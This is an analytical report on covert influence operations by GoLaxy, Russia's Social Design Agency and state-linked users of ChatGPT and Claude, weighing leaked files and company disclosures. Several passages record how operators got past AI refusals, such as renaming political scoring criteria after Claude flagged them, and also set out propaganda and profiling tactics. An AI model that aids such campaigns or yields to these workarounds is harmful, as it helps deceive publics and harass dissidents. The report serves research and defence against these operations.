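### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States

GoLaxy's main success story came from Hong Kong, around the time Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020. The company said it had filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to the Times, it then pushed out messages that played down public opposition to the law. GoLaxy's success in Hong Kong is a sales claim. Benson pointed out that the company's own documents are the only source for it, and no outsider has checked whether the 3,000 were the right people. The work also had little to do with widening a division, because the dispute was already public and GoLaxy's client wanted to reduce it.

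The Taiwan material is more relevant to social division. The files include a weekly report on online opinion for 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections. It covered 634,448 items, compared the main parties' narratives and tracked several candidates' media exposure. The NATO researchers collected about as many posts for their exercise on the farmers' protests, so a small research team could have handled this volume. Because the report is a finished product, it is good evidence that GoLaxy was monitoring the election, but it doesn't show what any client did with the results.

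In December 2023 GoLaxy also recommended specific messages that it or others could use to exploit differences in Taiwanese public opinion. The recommendation is the clearest link in the files between monitoring a society and trying to divide it. The Times couldn't tell whether anyone sent the messages. The Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposes, won the presidency. Benson noted that the win is weak evidence about whether any interference worked, because nobody knows how large the party's margin would have been without it.

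In another project, which existed only as a plan, GoLaxy proposed to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. Each group was to contain at least 1,000 key people. This quota could have made the sorting less accurate, because it set each group's minimum size before anyone had looked at the data. If the articles mentioned only 600 friendly figures, the system would have to put 400 other people in that group to meet the quota. A related plan called for at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English.

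GoLaxy also claimed to hold a database on Taiwan with profiles of 170 politicians, records of 75 parties, over 13,000 religious organisations and almost 24,000 civic associations, and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant. The company had taken the household records from closed databases, although it said its products rely mainly on open sources. The lists of parties and associations are a useful guide to Taiwan's lasting divisions, which need organisations to speak for each side, but a clerk could compile them without AI. The database also recorded each party's attitude towards China, which Taiwanese parties don't usually hide.

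Accounts of the material on Congress differ. The Times reported profiles of 117 current and former members. Those listed were all Republicans, but the paper said GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too. The Online Citizen describes a template for US elections that covered every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. One account may be a misreading of the other. The files also mention thousands of journalists, political figures and right-wing influencers, but they don't show how detailed the information was or what GoLaxy meant to do with it. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

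| Item in the GoLaxy files | Status | Evidence from outside the files |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 Hong Kong users filtered to about 3,000 | Sales claim | None of its accuracy or effect |
| Report on 634,448 items about Taiwan | Finished work | None of how clients used it |
| Messages to exploit Taiwanese differences | Finished advice | None that anyone sent them |
| Sorting Taiwanese figures into four groups | Plan | None |
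| At least 100 virtual personas | Plan | None |
| Profiles of US politicians | Sales claim, with screenshots | No US campaign seen by former officials |
| Fake accounts on foreign platforms | Confirmed on a small scale | Four accounts traced by Doublethink Lab |

Doublethink Lab was confident that GoLaxy ran the four accounts, partly because GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that the accounts identified so far are at an early stage and don't appear to be part of sophisticated campaigns.

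### China's public-sentiment industry

GoLaxy is one of many Chinese companies that sell services for monitoring and steering public opinion. Ohlberg traces the industry to the Communist Party's fear of "public opinion incidents", surges of online anger that can damage officials' careers. GoLaxy's early advertising cited the 2008 Sanlu scandal over contaminated milk powder as an example. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents, and universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus started buying monitoring services.

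The market is crowded. Many of the firms belong to state media groups, and others, like GoLaxy, are spin-offs from research institutes. Public procurement records show government offices buying from many vendors, often local ones. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences trains people and develops technology, then sets up companies to sell the results to the state.

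Many vendors also sell software for posting comments. Chinese officials have long organised people to do this, including a network of 20 million part-time volunteers under the Communist Youth League. Ohlberg found that the newer systems, though marketed as "smart", still depend heavily on human operators. One such product, from the Beijing company Wisdom Star, mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Fully autonomous systems, in which AI writes and posts on its own, seem to be mostly in testing.

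Ohlberg also doubts that products built for use at home will work as well abroad. Inside China, platforms cooperate when a client wants a hostile post deleted, while foreign platforms look for fake accounts and remove them. Foreign audiences are more varied, and few Chinese operators write foreign languages well enough to pass as locals. A domestic system warns officials of discontent early so that they can calm or bury it, whereas someone who wants to divide another country needs to make discontent worse. The monitoring tools might transfer fairly easily, but the methods for responding probably wouldn't.

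Generative AI helps most with language. Ohlberg thinks it will probably ease the shortage of skilled writers and make it cheaper to create believable personas. Some firms already look abroad for business. Even officials in small Chinese cities now want vendors to monitor Western platforms, mainly because complaints about local government can start there. Much of the industry's foreign activity may therefore extend domestic control to Chinese speakers overseas.

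### The Social Design Agency

Ilya Gambashidze, a Russian sociologist, founded the Social Design Agency, which specialises in election campaigns. Since 2022 it has worked with a sister company, Structura, on the Doppelganger campaign. The two companies copied the websites of news outlets such as The Washington Post, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, filled the copies with pro-Russian articles, and spread links to them through fake accounts and advertisements.

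The evidence here is stronger than for GoLaxy because it comes from several independent sources. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent argued for seizing 32 internet domains and attached translated documents from the agency. An affidavit has to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Several European news outlets obtained another set of files the same year, and Ukrinform's *Putin's troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* reports that European intelligence sources judged them authentic. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* reports a further leak in 2026, from a workplace chat platform that both Kremlin officials and agency staff used.

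The affidavit describes Gambashidze's notes from at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In January 2023 his tasks included listing ways of "stirring inter-ethnic, religious, racial, and political conflicts" in target countries. He was also told to plan work through the media of emigrant communities, such as Armenians in France and Turks in Germany. Private notes of instructions are better evidence of intent than a sales document, since their author wasn't trying to impress anyone. They also show that officials and consultants chose which divisions to target in meetings, by naming communities that were already well known.

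One of the agency's proposals, titled "International Conflict Incitement", aimed to "escalate internal tensions" in Germany and France. A manual for work on Ukraine listed "sowing discord in the population" as one of its main themes. A plan for the United States listed eight topics for exploiting the high level of polarization in American society. It called for as little fake news and as much realistic information as possible.

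The American plan seems to be based on general impressions and a few headline figures, such as the president's approval rating. It describes one party's supporters as left-wing "globalists" and the other's as "normal people", with little of the detachment that would help an outsider understand both sides. Nothing in the plan suggests that software found this division.

The target groups were broad and would have been familiar to any American political consultant. One project planned separate messages for voters in six swing states, and Axios' *Russia backed widespread election interference scheme, DOJ says* (2024) notes that the project's audiences included residents of conservative states. Another project addressed Jewish communities in Israel and the United States. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) describes a site for LGBTQ+ readers with articles on trans youth and athletes.

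The agency closely monitored particular people, keeping a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, including politicians, journalists, comedians and veterans. A second list held over 1,900 "anti-influencers", who, in the FBI agent's view, posted content that the agency considered contrary to Russian aims. Americans made up about 21% of the first list and 26% of the second, or roughly 590 and 490 people. The agency fed the results of its monitoring into dashboards that tracked public opinion. According to the affidavit, it used these to measure whether its campaigns were working.

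The Ukraine manual divided the work into monitoring, analytics, content production and content delivery. GoLaxy divided GoPro in almost the same way, but with a separate function for finding targets. The manual's section on Facebook advertising is the closest the agency's documents come to automated segmentation. For each item, the agency would use location, age, hobbies and other traits to pick the groups to which it could do the most "psychological damage". It would then adjust the next advertisements based on how people reacted.

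This is ordinary advertising practice put to a hostile use, with sorting tools that Facebook built for commercial advertisers. The agency could record comments and clicks, but these do not show whether the campaign did lasting damage, and an angry comment may come from someone who was already angry. This part of the work did go beyond proposals. The FBI found advertisements linked to Doppelganger in Meta's records, and CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) documents the campaign's use of Meta's advertising system since 2022.

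The files from 2026 include offline operations. *Engineering Human Souls*, by pdjukes, recounts one in which people left severed pigs' heads marked with President Macron's name outside mosques in Paris, a way to set religious groups against each other that does not require AI. VSquare reports that a Serbian court convicted three men over one such provocation and found that Russian intelligence had directed it. Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* describes efforts to deepen divisions in Israel through immigrants from the former Soviet Union and through unrest among Arab citizens.

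### How much people did and how much software did

The leaked files allow a rough comparison of the two firms. The GoLaxy column mostly records what the company claimed.

| Task | GoLaxy | Social Design Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Find a division | Software tracked topics, within disputes that were already well known | Officials and consultants chose it |
| Choose the people to reach | Software filtered accounts | Staff compiled lists, and Facebook's tools sorted audiences |
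| Make the messages | AI tools drafted and rewrote text | Staff wrote and edited, with AI for some images and videos |
| Distribute them | A dashboard ran fake accounts, but creating accounts was slow | Staff used fake accounts, bots and paid advertisements |

The word "bot" can mislead. The agency's plan for comments in France and Germany called for operatives to write them "on behalf of the bots", so at least some of the "bots" were fake accounts run by people. The target was 1,000 comments a day in each country. If a comment takes two minutes, that is about 33 hours of work per country, or a day's work for four people. A language model would make this cheaper, but the agency could have met its target without one.

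The agency also paid translators. The FBI found at least 27 of their invoices, including at least one from December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The translators may have used software themselves. According to the manual on Ukraine, each article would be professionally edited and come with ten comments and three teasers, which suggests an editorial office with a set routine.

The affidavit's evidence of generative AI use is narrower. Meta's records pointed to the apparent use of AI tools to make images and videos for negative advertisements about American politicians, but there is no sign that AI helped the agency decide which Americans to set against each other. Jewish World Review reports that the 2026 files, the latest of which date from April, describe the agency's more recent attempts to influence the sources that search engines and language models rely on.

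GoLaxy appears to have automated more, at least in monitoring, since reading four million posts a day requires software. But The Record reports that the firm employed nearly 1,000 people, so it was far from fully automated, and no public evidence shows how much of its output reached foreign readers without a person checking it.

### Why contractors exaggerate

Neither contractors nor their clients gain much from an honest test of the results. Contractors have an obvious reason to overstate them, since the client decides whether to renew the contract. Clients may also have a reason to believe the contractors, since an official who has spent a budget on propaganda would rather report a success to his superiors than a waste of money.

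Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who has studied influence operations for years, said on the podcast about GoLaxy that Chinese operators boast in leaked documents about how many messages they posted but seldom mention whether anyone replied. When her team examined such networks, most of the accounts had never received a response. She could not recall a Chinese network that had demonstrably caused a viral moment. The Russian contractor Fabrica claimed that only 1% of its accounts were ever found and that it was changing opinion in Ukraine. Some of the stories it claimed to have planted did circulate there, but DiResta saw no way to show that they came from Fabrica.

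GoLaxy's claims fit this pattern. It said that GoPro "has already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments", but gave no details that a client could check. The company also used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's strict Covid policy, in an attempt to build support for it. The Times found little sign that this made a difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to drop the policy.

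Some of the Social Design Agency's promises were implausible. It proposed a website of news and opinion about Ukraine that would have more than 30,000 readers a day and over 25 million views within six months. Even with 30,000 readers every day from the launch, each would have had to open between four and five pages per visit to reach that total. According to pdjukes, one of the agency's measures of success in Germany was the far-right AfD party polling at 20%. A party's support depends on the economy, immigration and its rivals' mistakes, so the agency could have claimed success for a rise it did not cause.

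Investigators can unintentionally help a contractor sell its services, especially if their public reports dwell on how dangerous an operation is. The agency kept a document that summarised 15 publications about Doppelganger by Meta, Microsoft, newspapers and governments. It described Western countries as "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked files and concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the agency used them to strengthen its own position.

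Contractors can easily exaggerate their effects, but it is harder to fake the work itself. File names on the translation invoices matched headlines on the fake Washington Post and Fox News sites, so the agency was producing what it billed for. Internal records can also be frank. Gambashidze noted in July 2022 that Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official in charge, had called the task "impossible". According to a later memo, platforms were blocking comments that linked to the agency's own sites. But the memo was a proposal for a new commenting service, so this admission helped to sell it.

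GoLaxy's claims about its technology may also be more plausible than its claims about results. Goldstein argues that much of what the company described is now easy to build, and that he could run parts of it on a laptop. In an experiment, he and his colleagues used people's LinkedIn pages to generate personal emails inviting them to present a paper at a distant conference, followed by an AI-generated phone call. He reported that 70% to 80% clicked through. This result is worrying for fraud and espionage, but it is much weaker evidence about political influence, because clicking on a flattering invitation is very different from coming to hate one's neighbours.

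Benson's research now starts with finding GoLaxy's personas, because researchers can't measure what GoLaxy achieved without first identifying them. They don't know whether there are a few or many.

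## OpenAI's reports on the influence operations it has banned

Some people who run influence operations use ChatGPT for their daily work, so OpenAI can read what they typed. A leaked sales document, by contrast, shows what a contractor promised a client. OpenAI began publishing cases in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers and fraudsters as well as influence operations.

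### What OpenAI can and cannot see

OpenAI's investigators can read an operator's prompts, any files the operator uploaded and ChatGPT's answers, and can see when an account was active and in what language. The company does not allow access from China or Russia, so operators there hide their location. Its attributions therefore rest largely on clues such as prompts written in Chinese during office hours in China, so it qualifies most of them with "likely".

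These records can be very revealing because people use ChatGPT as an office assistant. In an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review" and described in June 2025, the operators had ChatGPT draft a performance review explaining how they had set up and run their fake accounts. The accounts' online activity closely matched the review. But employees have much the same reason to exaggerate to a boss as contractors have to exaggerate to a client, and several of the cases below depend on such documents.

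OpenAI can't see what an operator does with another company's model. It also can't see posts going out, so its investigators search the internet for text that matches ChatGPT's answers and read the view counts that platforms display. This method misses rewritten posts and posts that platforms have already deleted. It often can't separate real viewers from fake ones, and it doesn't show whether readers changed their opinions.

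OpenAI's reports cover only the ChatGPT users it caught and chose to write about, so they can't show how common influence operations are. They are more useful for showing the different kinds of work a single operator does. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a user who generated English insults about the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and Spanish articles attacking the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, at least one of them as sponsored content. Someone who saw only the insults would have taken the user for part of Spamouflage, a large pro-Chinese network whose posts are mostly ignored.

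### Requests to monitor and profile people

Operators seldom asked ChatGPT to analyse a foreign audience. The clearest requests for help with analysis came from users who wanted to build surveillance tools.

The first of these cases, "Peer Review", dates from February 2025. A group of accounts, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write sales descriptions of a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. The tool would supposedly read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and pick out conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls for human rights demonstrations. The operators claimed their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify any of this.

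One of the accounts also had ChatGPT correct computer code that seemed to belong to the tool. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for the analysis. So ChatGPT helped build and advertise the tool but, as far as OpenAI could see, did not power it. The accounts did use ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. All of this activity concerned critics of the Chinese government, and it does not show an attempt to set Americans or Germans against each other.

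The "probe" that OpenAI described in October 2025 sounds closer to a search for social divisions. A user who may have been in China asked for promotional materials and project plans for a tool, supposedly for a government client, that would scan six Western platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Again the user didn't ask ChatGPT to do the scanning, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether any government had used the tool. The ethnic and religious topics would suit someone who wanted to inflame divisions, but they would equally suit a Chinese censor, for whom they are standard sensitive subjects.

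Other requests from the same period were about policing. One user wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and a third who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the organisers' names nor the funding. OpenAI thought the users were individuals acting on their own initiative, not government offices that had adopted ChatGPT.

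Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, ran a domestic operation that used ChatGPT both to analyze political posts and to write messages based on that analysis. It gave ChatGPT social media posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and other political news and asked which themes would suit a reply. It then had ChatGPT write large numbers of short comments on each theme, most of which praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. A foreign operator could work the same way, although in this case the feud between the country's two top politicians was already national news. None of the comments OpenAI found received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

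OpenAI's records contain few examples of audience analysis, but that is only weak evidence that foreign operators don't do it. They have good reason to sort posts with an open-weight model instead, because OpenAI can't see that activity. The code in "Peer Review" is consistent with this explanation.

### Posts on both sides of American disputes

"Uncle Spam", from June 2025, is the case that best combines analysis with an attempt to divide. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from Meta, which had first reported the same Chinese network in 2022. The operators had ChatGPT write comments for and against tariffs, often in the same session, and posted them on X. OpenAI concluded that they were probably trying to exploit existing American divisions rather than promote one ideology.

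This reading of the tariff posts is reasonable, but OpenAI reproduced one post from each side and gave no count, so it isn't clear how evenly the operators divided their effort. They were less balanced elsewhere, inventing personas of American military veterans who were all critical of the Trump administration, along with a logo for a group called "Veterans for Justice".

"Sneer Review" also argued both sides of an American dispute, producing some comments that praised the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and others that condemned it. Two operations of probable Chinese origin did this within a few months, which is better evidence of a method than a single case would be.

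An operation that argues both sides isn't always trying to divide people, because a fake quarrel can also make an empty comment section look lively. In "Nine—emdash Line", an operation of probable Chinese origin from October 2025, one of the operation's accounts called the Hong Kong democracy activists Jimmy Lai and Jeffrey Ngo criminals, and another replied that they were brave. Every reaction to the first post came from the operation's own accounts, so the exchange had no visible audience to divide.

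The "Uncle Spam" operators also repeatedly asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They wanted guidance on searching the profiles for personal characteristics and links to organisations. OpenAI thought they might have meant to sort people into categories, which would be audience segmentation. No other foreign operation with divisive content in OpenAI's published cases comes as close to doing this.

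However, the evidence covers only the operators' requests. OpenAI doesn't report that they sorted anyone or aimed posts at a particular group, and profile data has other uses, such as making invented veterans look real or finding accounts to reply to. Most of the network's posts on X received few or no likes or reposts, and OpenAI put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. If the operators did use the data to choose their audience, it had no visible benefit.

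### What operators asked ChatGPT to write

Most requests were for text, and the disputes involved were usually well known. Storm-2035, an Iranian network, prompted in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time, which accounts posing as local residents then posted on X. The Spanish tweets defended Latino rights against the Trump administration, and the English ones supported Scottish independence and Irish reunification.

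The network sometimes mixed up its personas. One account, which usually posted in English about Scotland, wrote in Spanish about Gaza. Typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

Some operators asked ChatGPT for help with planning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had it work on commercial proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The user's options for Madagascar included inflaming protests on the ground. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently for an African country, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Most of that work would have needed people locally, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals.

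AI mostly helped the operators with speed and language. When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR that AI helped operators produce more and translate better. He added that they had mixed AI with human writing rather than switching to it entirely (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI made a similar judgment about the research requests in "Nine—emdash Line", such as a search for niche forums. ChatGPT's answers resembled those of a search engine, so they may have given the operators convenience but no new ability.

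### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The fullest case began in mid-October 2025. A person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user proposed six lines of attack:

1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
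2. Criticise her position on immigrants, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents.
3. Build up online pressure over the cost of living, using both fake accounts and real Japanese internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

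Immigration, living costs, the far right and tariffs were all current disputes in Japan, and the user named them before ChatGPT had contributed anything. The plan doesn't mention any data on Japanese opinion or any attempt to divide the public into groups. Its main purpose was to discredit one politician who had offended Beijing, and it used these disputes to do so.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October the same user came back with a status report and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report described an operation against Takaichi that was already running and covered the first five lines of attack in the draft but not Inner Mongolia. It claimed that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

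OpenAI then looked for the operation online and found the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The posts had started in late October. Some included cartoons that linked Takaichi to the far right or criticized the effect of tariffs on Japanese farmers. In November a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons, which suggests somebody had corrected the operators' Japanese. Pixiv listed four of one account's five cartoons as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

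Hardly anyone saw this material. The operation's YouTube videos had at most four views each, most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no reactions, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, since the user said that the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Those removals may partly explain the small audience.

ChatGPT refused to plan the attack, but the operation went ahead anyway. The refusal may have delayed the operators or made the plan worse, but the user had already supplied the themes, the targets and most of the methods, so there was little left to withhold. The user kept access to ChatGPT for at least two more weeks after the refusal, which is how OpenAI learned that the plan had gone ahead. The same user also relied on ChatGPT to edit reports about what the user called "cyber special operations".

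Those reports described a much larger effort. One claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were working on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports listed more than 100 tactics and thousands of accounts. The user said the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim about the models. If it is true, OpenAI couldn't see most of the analysis this report is concerned with.

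The main targets were Chinese dissidents, and one tactic was to stoke tensions within dissident communities, an attempt to widen divisions within a small group of exiles. Some of the user's claims matched real events. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also claimed that operators had disguised themselves as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, but OpenAI could not check this.

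In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. Like GoLaxy's admissions of weakness, the figure is fairly believable. It may even overstate genuine engagement, since some of the shares could have come from the operation's own accounts.

Harassment can succeed despite low reach, because a campaign to frighten one person only has to reach that person. According to the reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI took these claims seriously, although three of the accounts the user described attacking were still active at the end of November 2025.

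### The campaigns about data centres and tariffs

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more sets of Chinese accounts. One ran the campaign that blamed data centres for American electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested content in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Some of their Chinese comments repeated antisemitic claims about "Jewish capital".

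The requests again had little to do with analysing the American public. The data-centre operators did use ChatGPT to work on an internal report about Facebook, which proposed combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements and testing different topics, formats and audiences. Facebook's advertising system would have done the sorting, as it did for the Social Design Agency. OpenAI doesn't report that the team ran these tests on Americans.

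ChatGPT also turned down some of this work. It refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", for the data-centre operators. When a user in the tariff campaign asked for a system to track what "key persons" posted online, ChatGPT produced about 500 words on storing and managing data but didn't explain how to collect it.

OpenAI put the activity in Category One. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) described it mainly as a sign that pro-China operators were testing AI on existing American divisions.

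OpenAI had more at stake in this case than in the others. It needs data centres to train and run its models, so opposition to them threatens its business. Its report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth, which is the industry's argument for building more. X accounts connected to the tariff campaign had also targeted the company by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Outsiders can't check the prompts on which the attribution is based.

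None of this makes the findings wrong. The report acknowledges that the debate over data centres is legitimate, and it doesn't claim that the campaign changed anyone's mind. The greater risk is in how others use a case like this. In The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*, the congressman John Moolenaar said that the Chinese Communist Party was working to divide Americans, and that state media had openly tried to do so over data centres. The operators took their complaint about electricity bills from a regional newspaper, but a reader could easily conclude that Americans who make the same complaint are repeating Chinese propaganda.

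The operators used an American model to attack American AI, which OpenAI found ironic and could not explain. The operators' choice shows that not all Chinese contractors rely on Chinese models, although the reports about "cyber special operations" might suggest they all do.

### Why some posts spread and others did not

An unplanned comparison in the Rybar case gives a rough idea of how much a post's text affects its reach. The main user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57.

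| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was a more likely explanation than the use of AI, since AI had written all six posts. This is probably right, but six posts is a small sample. The texts were not identical, and the larger account also did better per follower, so something besides its size may have helped. Without any human-written posts, the comparison also can't show whether a person would have done better or worse than ChatGPT.

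Nimmo told NPR in 2024 that operators with good content still struggle if they can't get it in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, found that the operations had not gained meaningfully larger audiences by using the company's services. According to DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, operators could produce more and better material by October 2026, but it was still an open question whether their campaigns influenced public opinion.

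### Fake institutions and fake journalists

Operators who lack followers can use other people's reputations to appear credible. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 centred on the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

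The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably and criticised Western governments for giving up their independence. In its reports, the institute told French readers that President Macron was selling off their country and told Germans that they needed politicians loyal to the people, not to company boards in New York. These messages appeal to distrust of elites, which fits an effort to turn citizens against their governments better than an effort to turn them against each other.

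ChatGPT played a small part. The operators had it write promotional posts and replies to real users of the newsletter service Substack, mostly in English and without any trace of Russian. One operator used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked it for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. An apparent machine translation on the institute's website rendered Germany's "traffic-light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

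Most posts had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The institute disputed press coverage of the case in an angry, unsigned statement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* points out that the statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of any partnership with the institute, whose website still claimed one. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

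OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two cases. In the Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", a network placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that the network posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began that year.

The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", ran a fake research centre in Latin America that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) says its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, although some of the work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible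 Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) calls the Iranian and Russian campaigns the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. OpenAI had already put two operations at the low end of Category Four in February 2026. One of them, the Russian "No Bell", placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained expert, who doesn't seem to exist.

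| Operation | Origin | Where the content appeared | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035 | Iran | Fake accounts on X | One |
| Data centres and tariffs | China | Fake accounts on X | One |
| Uncle Spam | China | Fake accounts on several platforms | Two |
| Burke Institute | Russia | Its own website, Telegram channels and social media | Low Three |
| Rybar | Russia | Large accounts on Telegram and X | High Three |
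| No Bell | Russia | African news sites | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles by fake journalists | Four |
| Dark Clark | Russia | News outlets, school events and a fake research centre | Five |

The ratings rise as operators move from fake accounts to real publications, partly because the scale counts an article on a little-read news site as mainstream coverage even if an operator paid for it. Ratings can also fall when new evidence appears. OpenAI first put the Russian operation "Stop News" in Category Three because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. Later research, including work by the French agency VIGINUM, found that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add the content without the sites' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

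The operation with the highest rating made little use of ChatGPT for propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the "Dark Clark" operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. People in Latin America did much of the centre's published research themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

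## Reports from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

In OpenAI's cases, operators mostly asked for text and seldom for an analysis of a foreign audience. This may be true of most operators or only of those who use ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft see different users and different parts of an operation, so their findings are a partial check on whether the pattern holds beyond ChatGPT.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic tied four of the report's nine influence operations to a government or state media, and the report covers surveillance separately. The company found none of this activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models.

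### State-linked influence operations

The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude for office administration as well as propaganda. The operator supplied the talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that praised the government and the Wagner mercenaries and attacked France and the opposition. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help the operator decide whom to fire. When Claude flagged the scoring as political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

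The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the operator switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a branch of Wagner's influence work that Russia's foreign intelligence service apparently took over in late 2023. The operation's Category Four rating is based mainly on broadcasts by Wagner's own radio station.

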